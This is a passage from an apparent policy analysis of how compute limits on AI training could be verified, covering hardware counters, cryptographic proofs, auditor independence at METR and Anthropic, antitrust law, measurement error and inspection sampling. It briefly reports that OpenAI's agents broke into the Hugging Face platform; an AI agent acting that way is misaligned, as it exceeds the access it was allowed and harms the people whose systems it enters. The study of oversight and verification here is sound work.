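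Faults create a political problem as well as a technical one. If inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, false accusations will destroy the agreement. But operators who cheat will have little to fear if they can blame every mismatch on a faulty machine. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether a mismatch came from error or malice, but leaves the details open.

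Much of the equipment already exists in some form. Stock exchanges and police forces, for example, use network taps. But nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would find its mistakes. The system suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained group, and taps on the group's outside connections would capture customers' requests and the model's answers. Training uses far more chips, which exchange enormous amounts of data, so an inspector would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal links.

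### Are totals enough?

Cankaya argues that checking totals, such as the FLOP in a training run or the split between training and inference, won't stop a state determined to cheat. Inspectors can learn little from totals about whether the state is running an unapproved model, or using an approved one for a banned purpose such as fraud. Cankaya proposes recording enough to identify every calculation by a model, so that inspectors could later check almost any rule.

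The argument is strong for a treaty that regulates models and their uses, and it also applies to an allocation rule. It matters less for a cap on all of a company's computing, where a reliable total would be enough. A cap on individual training runs falls in between, because the inspector would have to tell one run from another but wouldn't need to know what customers had asked. Recording every calculation to enforce such a cap would create a large store of private data that someone would have to protect.

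### Signed records from the chips

A chip could also record its own computing use. Chips with suitable security features hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about their activity. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it. If the chip counted its operations and signed the total, an auditor would know the number of FLOP almost exactly. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other layer.

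But a signature doesn't show that the count was right. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the counters on today's chips, so the operator could make up the figures or replay old ones from an approved job. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts FLOP, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, not for resisting fraud.

Ansari describes two sturdier designs. One would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would prevent further work once it ran out. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other design would place a second processor in a tamper-proof case, between the AI chip and everything it connects to. One processor is easier to protect than 10,000 blocks, but an attacker would have to defeat only one device. Nobody has published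 how much this design would slow the AI chip.

Neither design exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Anyone relying on the signatures would also have to trust the manufacturer, and Chinese and American inspectors may not trust chips from each other's companies. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible.

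### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography lets an inspector check a calculation without trusting the operator or the chip, provided the mathematics and the software are sound. The operator first publishes a hash of its model, which commits the operator to that model without revealing it. The operator then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that the committed model turned a particular input into a particular output. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the model, so the operator doesn't have to trust the inspector to keep it secret.

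The proof covers only the calculation that the operator chose to prove, not whatever else the chips did that day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also cite research in which a "hollow" model passed such a proof with little computation, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the operator did all the work it claimed. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback that could replace the sealed computers if the technology matures.

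Like proofs, re-runs can't rule out undeclared work, so an inspector enforcing a cap would also need evidence that the chips had little capacity to spare. Cankaya suggests getting this evidence by filling a server's unused memory with random data and demanding pieces of it back at short notice. A server that had used the space for something else couldn't answer in time.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three standards, any one of which would let such checks substantially slow training in data centres that are supposed to run only inference. The operator could prove what happened to more than 95% of the computation or memory, inspectors could wipe the memory every few minutes, or re-running the outputs could limit hidden data to less than 0.01% of the output capacity. According to the post, no known prototype meets any of these standards. Even the first would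 be too loose for a low cap. In the month of 72 million chip-hours, the remaining 5% could provide about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the draft treaty.

### The case for starting with ordinary counters

While engineers work on more complex methods, inspectors could begin by reading the power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use that Nvidia's chips already report to ordinary software. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the chips or reveal the model or its data. Gargiulo and Kulp discuss an earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, whose software used such readings to identify training with an average accuracy of 98%, but detected only 43% of runs that used the disguise that was hardest to detect.

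Publicly funded computing centres could publish these readings along with a label for each job. They can have both the labels and enough chips to make the data realistic. Frontier companies have the chips but probably wouldn't label their jobs, while most independent researchers have labels but few chips. Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and has trained Apertus, an AI model whose weights and training data are public, so its operators have fewer secrets to protect. Researchers could use readings from such a cluster to find out whether false alarms do affect thousands of chips at once. The same sites could later add current probes and network taps.

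Satellite navigation offers a loose precedent. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, the official channels explained very little. Within about two months, volunteers had built their own network of receivers to monitor the satellites. They could do so because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the EU publishes the signal format. A data centre's readings, by contrast, stay inside it until the operator releases them.

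An open scheme would therefore start with the operators that nobody suspects. It could still establish the false-alarm rates and common formats that any later inspection would need. But a company under suspicion might publish its counter readings, which it can forge, and then argue that it has already accepted enough verification.

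## Who could audit the declarations, and what would keep them independent?

Whatever the instruments record, someone still has to judge whether an alarm has an innocent cause and whether a job really was safety research. If the company under inspection can influence that person, better instruments won't help much. Outsiders can't easily see whether an auditor is neutral, but they can get answers to six factual questions:

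- Who appoints the auditor?
- Who pays?
- Which records, machines and staff can the auditor reach?
- Who can edit or block the report?
- Who can dismiss the auditor or decline to renew the arrangement?
- Who checks the auditor's own work?

Whether audited parties can safely pay their auditor depends on who can choose or replace it. Raymond Basin's pumpers could safely pay their watermaster because no single pumper could replace it, whereas each plant in Gujarat chose the auditor it paid.

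### The Accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about safeguards. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safeguards work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could therefore pick and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, and replace one it found too strict.

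The Accord's safeguards cover what models do, such as helping with cyberattacks or breaking into other systems, but not how much computing a company uses. The signatories also don't include two companies whose records a compute auditor would want, because they rent chips to leading developers. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord also isn't legally enforceable.

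Illinois has gone further. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles those in California and New York, so the auditors will probably spend their time on safety frameworks and incident reports. They would have no cap or allocation rule to check a compute declaration against. A yearly audit would also be far too slow to enforce a low cap.

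### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei calls this the key step in verifying any promise about the pace of development.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

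METR's terms protect its report fairly well. Its appointment is less secure, because Anthropic chose METR and made the commitment voluntarily, so Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. Amodei now proposes to put embedded evaluators into law, which could take that decision away from the company.

The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It may be able to see compute records, which aren't on that list. But without the architecture, an auditor wouldn't know the number of parameters and would have to estimate FLOP from chips and utilisation alone. Without customer data, the auditor would also struggle to confirm that jobs labelled as serving customers really were.

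Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Evaluators who did see the compute figures might not be able to publish them, because Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

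OpenAI also said in September that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, cites two people who said that, on 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, although it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and would let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

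The negotiators also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That bar would protect trade secrets but weaken a compute audit. If a company claims to have leased 5,000 chips to a rival for a month, the simplest check is to look for the lease in the rival's ledger, which an auditor confined to one company can't do.

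### What METR saw and what it could publish

Under a separate arrangement, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and is the best available test of what an outsider can establish.

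Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included training compute in many areas of research, improvements in utilisation, and spending on inference by AI agents. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it could hardly have established that from public estimates.

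That finding relied on Anthropic's figures without auditing them. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data for METR, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR's published summary mentions no supplier invoices or chip inventory that the evaluators could have used to check the compute figures. The method was reasonable because the evaluators wanted to know how fast the company was progressing, and Anthropic had little reason to hide a cluster. Under a cap, Anthropic might have a reason to hide one, and the same method could miss it.

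Anthropic then removed, from a report of about 100 pages, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, argued in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a road map and so worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of its rivals.

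The redactions didn't stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

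METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worthwhile despite them, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had worked for METR on different terms. In the autumn of 2026 the same evaluator thus had three sets of terms with the same company:

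| | Misalignment review | Acceleration assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal version of one risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Company hardware, office and internal systems |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact anything that wasn't public | Can redact only in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence | |

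Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked, probably because those reviewers had seen much less. A company will want to remove more from a report when the auditor can see more.

A compute audit could avoid some of this conflict, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether a company stayed under its limit. Revealing that would help rivals far less than an account of how Anthropic improves its models. The contract would have to bar the company from redacting this finding, even if the number of FLOP stays secret. If the contract simply listed "compute" among the categories the company can redact, the company could remove the finding the regulator needs. The auditor should also be able to give the full report to someone with the power to act on it.

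### The people an auditor needs to talk to

An auditor with access to every database still depends on employees to explain which records exist and what the job labels mean. That source can be fragile, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

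The three researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. Both could be partly true, since an employee can have a good reason to speak to an evaluator and still disclose protected information. But colleagues who watched the dispute may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. A compute audit would need a rule, agreed beforehand, that staff may give the auditor any record of computing use without asking a manager.

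On 14 October, according to CNA, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had asked in a public letter for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Auditors can also hold back for fear of losing access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. The Indian Express reports that they planned to spend two days there but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

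The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An evaluator that charges nothing can still risk losing future work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

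### Small nonprofits and large companies

METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than the rule for most auditors. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies. This threatens its independence less than a fee would, but a company could make METR's research more expensive by withdrawing it.

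METR is shorter of staff than of money. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a large budget for a team of evaluators, although the company with 72 million chip-hours a month would spend as much on chips in about two weeks, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, and putting six people at each of five leading developers would take 30.

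Hiring is difficult because the people who can understand a frontier company's records could also work there. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the nonprofit has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. An evaluator who hopes to join the audited company next year has a conflict of interest that rules about fees will not remove. A ban on moving to an audited company for a year or two would help, but it would make hiring even harder.

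Relying on donors is also risky, because they can change their priorities while a compute limit is still in force and needs auditors. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million from one funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. The same funder gave $2.7 million in March for Epoch AI's public tracker of data centres, which an inspector looking for undeclared chips might well use.

Nobody routinely repeats a nonprofit evaluator's work the way back-checkers repeated auditors' work in Gujarat. METR does publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that held several developers' compute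 logs would be a much more attractive target.

### Accountants

A compute balance is based largely on stock records and invoices, which accountants routinely check. An accounting firm could compare serial numbers with purchase records and rental contracts with bills. It would need help to judge whether a log was genuine or whether a project was safety research.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. To reduce such conflicts of interest, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit. These companies still pay their auditors, but the Act gave the choice of auditor to independent directors rather than managers, and set up a public board to inspect the audit firms.

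The Accord borrows the committee of independent directors but not the rest of the system. Anthropic's choice of Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator shows why the rest matters. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a critical report by Faculty could embarrass its parent company's partner. Under rules like those for financial auditors, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and being its business partner.

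### Could the companies audit one another?

The companies could also set up a joint body, as the pumpers near Los Angeles did. Together they have the expertise that outside auditors lack. But they might all prefer a lenient auditor, and American companies that agreed among themselves to limit training could break antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. Companies face criminal fines, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A court might see an agreement to train smaller models, or to release them later, as an agreement to offer customers less.

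Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be arguing much the same thing. They might do better to present their agreement as a technical safety standard, which courts usually treat more leniently.

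Sharing compute figures between rivals could be unlawful even without a limit on training. A company that knew a rival's planned training total could estimate when the rival's next model would arrive and relax its own efforts. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for exchanging sensitive technical details with Daimler and agreeing not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

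Several remedies are possible:

- **A law.** The government could set the limit itself, so that companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing on one. They may lawfully lobby for it together.
- **A sponsored agreement.** Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do.
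- **A review letter.** The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its letter doesn't stop customers from suing.
- **A go-between.** An outside auditor could collect each company's figures and tell the others only whether it had complied.

The go-between solves the problem of sharing figures, but an agreement between companies to limit training would still need protection from antitrust law. A company may lawfully limit itself, as Anthropic did with its 14 days, if it decides alone. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support. President Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't provide the legal protection, because a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by endorsing a voluntary agreement.

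### A government auditor and its critics

People who distrust company-led oversight would rather have a public body do the audits. Companies couldn't appoint or dismiss it, and a law could let it demand records from developers and compute providers. It could also see several companies' ledgers without creating a cartel. Governments already do some technical work of this kind. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes continuing access for the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and says governments have particular expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis.

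However, the company cooperated with that work, and finding a hidden training run would require powers to enter sites and question staff. A public body would also need enough money to hire people who understand the systems. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would otherwise be an obvious candidate, but it is underfunded.

Others fear that a government would misuse the access. It could order a punishing audit of a company that had criticised it, or overlook a breach by a company it favoured. Secrecy would make either easier. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to keep its method for vetting new models secret from everyone except a select group of companies. If it also kept its method for auditing compute secret, the public couldn't tell whether a company had passed fairly.

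Governments have misused inspections before. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Under U.N. Cover, Officials Now Say* (New York Times, 1999) reported that American spies had worked on the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's banned weapons. A compute auditor with access to customers' transcripts would have an even richer source of intelligence. That is a reason to keep the logs on the company's premises and to forbid the auditor to use them for anything except checking compliance with the compute limit.

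Critics are right to distrust both companies and government, so dividing the work would be safer. A public authority with a narrow mandate could assign auditors at random from an approved list, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Accountants would check the chips against the bills, and specialists such as METR would examine the computing jobs. A second team would repeat part of their work, and a company could challenge a finding in court.

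A levy on chip-hours could pay for this. At 1% of an assumed price of $2, the company with 72 million chip-hours a month would contribute about $17 million a year, whatever the auditors found. Companies would have no say over any auditor's fee, and the auditors wouldn't depend on donors. The authority would still depend on politicians, and a president who disliked the limit could leave its senior posts empty.

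## How much measurement error can a limit tolerate?

Even an independent auditor's measurement of computing use will contain some error. The authority enforcing the limit may therefore excuse a breach or punish a developer that complied. More accurate instruments make these mistakes rarer, but as long as some error remains, the authority must choose which mistake it would rather make, how many records to check and how heavy the penalty should be.

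### From a reading to a verdict

JCGM 106, the international guidance on such decisions, covers anything from a grocery scale to a blood sample. It forms the body of *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It distinguishes the highest true value the law permits from the highest reading an inspector accepts. The gap between the two is called the guard band.

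Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and the true figure may be up to 30% higher than the auditor's reading. (The European Commission lets developers' own estimates be off by the same percentage.) If the reading is 9 × 10^25, the run could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^26, which is over the cap. The auditor can be sure the developer stayed under the cap only if the reading is below 10^26 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^25.

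Under guarded acceptance, an authority accepts only readings far enough below the cap to allow for measurement error. Under simple acceptance, it accepts any reading up to the cap. Under guarded rejection, it acts only on clear evidence of a breach. If the cap is 10^26 and the true figure may be up to 30% lower than the reading, that evidence would be a reading above about 1.43 × 10^26.

| Rule | Highest reading accepted | Largest run that could pass | Smallest run that could fail |
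|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Simple acceptance | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Guarded rejection | 1.43 × 10^26 | 1.86 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Guarded acceptance puts the risk of measurement error on the developer, which would have to use little more than half the legal amount of computing to be certain of passing. Guarded rejection puts the risk on the public, because a developer could train with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and pass even if the auditor's reading were exactly right. Simple acceptance splits the risk between them, which is why metrologists also call it "shared risk". Under this rule, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50% when a reading is exactly at the limit.

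Real measurements seldom have a firm maximum error like the 30% in this example, so inspectors usually work with probabilities. OIML describes a police radar whose standard uncertainty, or typical error, is 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. If an auditor's readings of compute had a standard uncertainty of 10%, the same confidence would require a reading of about 1.45 × 10^26, which is 45% above the cap. A few extra kilometres an hour do little harm, but a 45% margin would in effect raise the cap on training.

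The choice of rule also affects how hard a developer will try to measure accurately. If better meters cut the possible error from 30% to 5%, guarded acceptance would raise the highest reading the developer is allowed from 7.7 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^25. The developer would have a reason to pay for the meters, just as American power stations have a reason to keep their monitors running. Under guarded rejection, a larger error loosens the limit, so the developer gains by keeping vague records.

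A court may still refuse to fine a company over a reading that an innocent company could have produced. One solution is to investigate doubtful readings before reaching a verdict. Laboratories do this when testing for nandrolone, a steroid that some animals produce naturally but that farmers may not use to promote growth. In OIML's example, the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory uses a second method to retest any sample that measures 2.37 or more. A compute authority could likewise accept readings below 7.7 × 10^25, penalise those above 1.43 × 10^26, and re-run part of the training when a reading falls in between.

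Forecasts raise the same problem before a run starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pre-training, but note that someone must first clarify how certain a developer has to be that the run will exceed the threshold.

A guard band protects only against unintentional error. The guidance assumes that any known bias in the readings has already been corrected, but a developer that hides a cluster biases them on purpose, and the resulting error could be far larger than 30%. Measurement error also matters most when true values are close to the limit. Few factories make products that only just meet the standard, but developers under a binding cap would have a strong incentive to train right up to it.

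### Thirty checks or three hundred

A developer's declaration may contain many thousands of entries, so an auditor will probably check a random sample. If a share f of the entries is false, a single check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of entries that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks |
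|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | more than 99.9% |

An auditor who checks ledger entries at random needs roughly 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, where f is the share of entries that are false. If 1% are false, that is about 300 checks. The length of the ledger hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a million entries as on 10,000, provided the same share is false.

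If the auditor picks entries at random, a developer could hide a whole secret run in one entry. If that were the only false entry among 10,000, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore pick random chip-hours and examine the jobs they belong to, so that a job with 5% of the chip-hours has a 5% chance of being picked on each draw.

Random checks are good at catching large frauds. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs for released models. If a company hid runs that made up the same share of its research compute, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Small runs are much harder to find. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company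 did that much computing in a quarter and hid a run of 10^24 FLOP in it, the hidden run would be 0.2% of the total, and the auditor would need about 1,500 checks for a similar chance of finding it.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, 300 checks of a ledger in which 1% of entries are false will find at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. Auditors may recognise fewer than half when staff have labelled capability experiments as safety research.

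If an auditor wrongly flags 1% of true entries and checks 300 entries at each company, 95% of honest companies will have at least one entry flagged. Treating a single flag as a breach would therefore be unreasonable. If a second auditor with the same error rate repeated each flagged check without knowing the first result, about 3% of honest companies would have a false flag confirmed.

### What a million dollars buys

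Detection deters a company only if the penalty is large enough. Under the earlier condition, a company cheats if V > p × F, so to deter it the penalty F must exceed V/p, the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a hidden run would gain a company $1 billion. If the authority would detect it 95% of the time, a penalty of about $1.05 billion is enough. If the authority would detect it only 26% of the time, the penalty must be about $3.8 billion.

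The rule for doubtful readings also affects how large the penalty must be, because a company is deterred only by the chance that the authority can prove a breach. If guarded rejection left half of the detected cases unpunished, a 26% chance of detection would become a 13% chance of punishment, and the necessary penalty would double to $7.7 billion.

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 each. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of that. The estimate relies partly on vague public statements by the developer, xAI, but the fine would still be tiny by comparison if the estimate were far off. Newer models have probably cost more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for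 all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the RAISE Act doesn't limit compute. But the statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The state could presumably seek a fine if a developer exceeded a compute limit it had written into that framework, which gives companies a small reason to leave such limits out. The attorney general would have to sue, and the fine would depend on how severe the violation was, whereas the American sulphur dioxide programme fines power stations automatically.

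The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be a more serious threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. To deter a company from a hidden run worth $1 billion, the authority would still need more than about a 72% chance of detecting and proving the breach.

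Forcing the company to delete the model would work differently, because it would take away the gain. But the deletion would have to happen before anyone copied the model or used it to train another. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about treaties, that monitors get no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### Three inspections or seven

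A state that breaks a treaty has less to fear from a court, so its rivals must decide for themselves how much doubt to accept. In negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in August 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". Kennedy later wrote to Khrushchev that the United States had reduced its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10, and hoped the Soviet Union would make a similar concession. The United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union still wouldn't accept more than three.

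Better seismology explains some of the American retreat on inspections. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the government believed underground tests below five kilotons could escape detection, but that advances in seismology had made its insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Suppose seismologists recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have a 3% chance. If better instruments cut the list to 20 tremors, three inspections would have a 15% chance, so the instruments would improve the odds more than the four inspections in dispute.

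But neither government could determine from seismology whether 15% was enough. The answer depended on how much a single secret test would help the cheater and how much an inspector might see on the way to the site. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in Washington disagreed among themselves. In a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, a witness supported a test ban but warned against accepting "illusory" obligations.

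*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report in Papers Past, reported in April 1963 that the United States and Britain were believed to have offered a compromise of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his own offer. According to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with diplomats, he signalled in July that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed one within 21 days of meeting in Moscow, after nearly a decade of talks.

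### Can a state prove compliance without giving away secrets?

Governments negotiating over compute would have similar numbers to settle. They would have to decide how large an undeclared run their monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, discussed such an agreement in War on the Rocks in August 2026. Under it, the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors observe it. Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification would make one another worse, in a loop:

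1. Monitors ask for records of chips, utilisation and network traffic. The same records could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing and which sites do military work.
2. AI tools help the monitors find forbidden runs, but also help them work out other things, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A state has to consider what future tools might extract from records that its rival has kept.
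3. The state therefore restricts the records, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home point to that doubt and demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, opponents used doubts about detecting cheating to argue against it. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, but whether a state could hide a test this way depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Neither side could determine from its technical arguments how much risk was acceptable.

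Daley doesn't think this makes agreement impossible. He wants systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Independent teams would test the systems against methods of cheating agreed in advance, which would make it harder for opponents to keep inventing new objections. This assumes both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part.

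Engineers who build verification tools are more hopeful that inspections can protect secrets. A few weeks before Daley's article, the hardware firm Amodo argued for "structured transparency" in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The parties would agree on a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips run only inference, and inspectors would check them without seeing the model's weights, the training data or customers' data. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes both failures and successes. Both firms would benefit if governments adopted the approach, so the published failures will be better evidence of whether it works than the firms' optimism.

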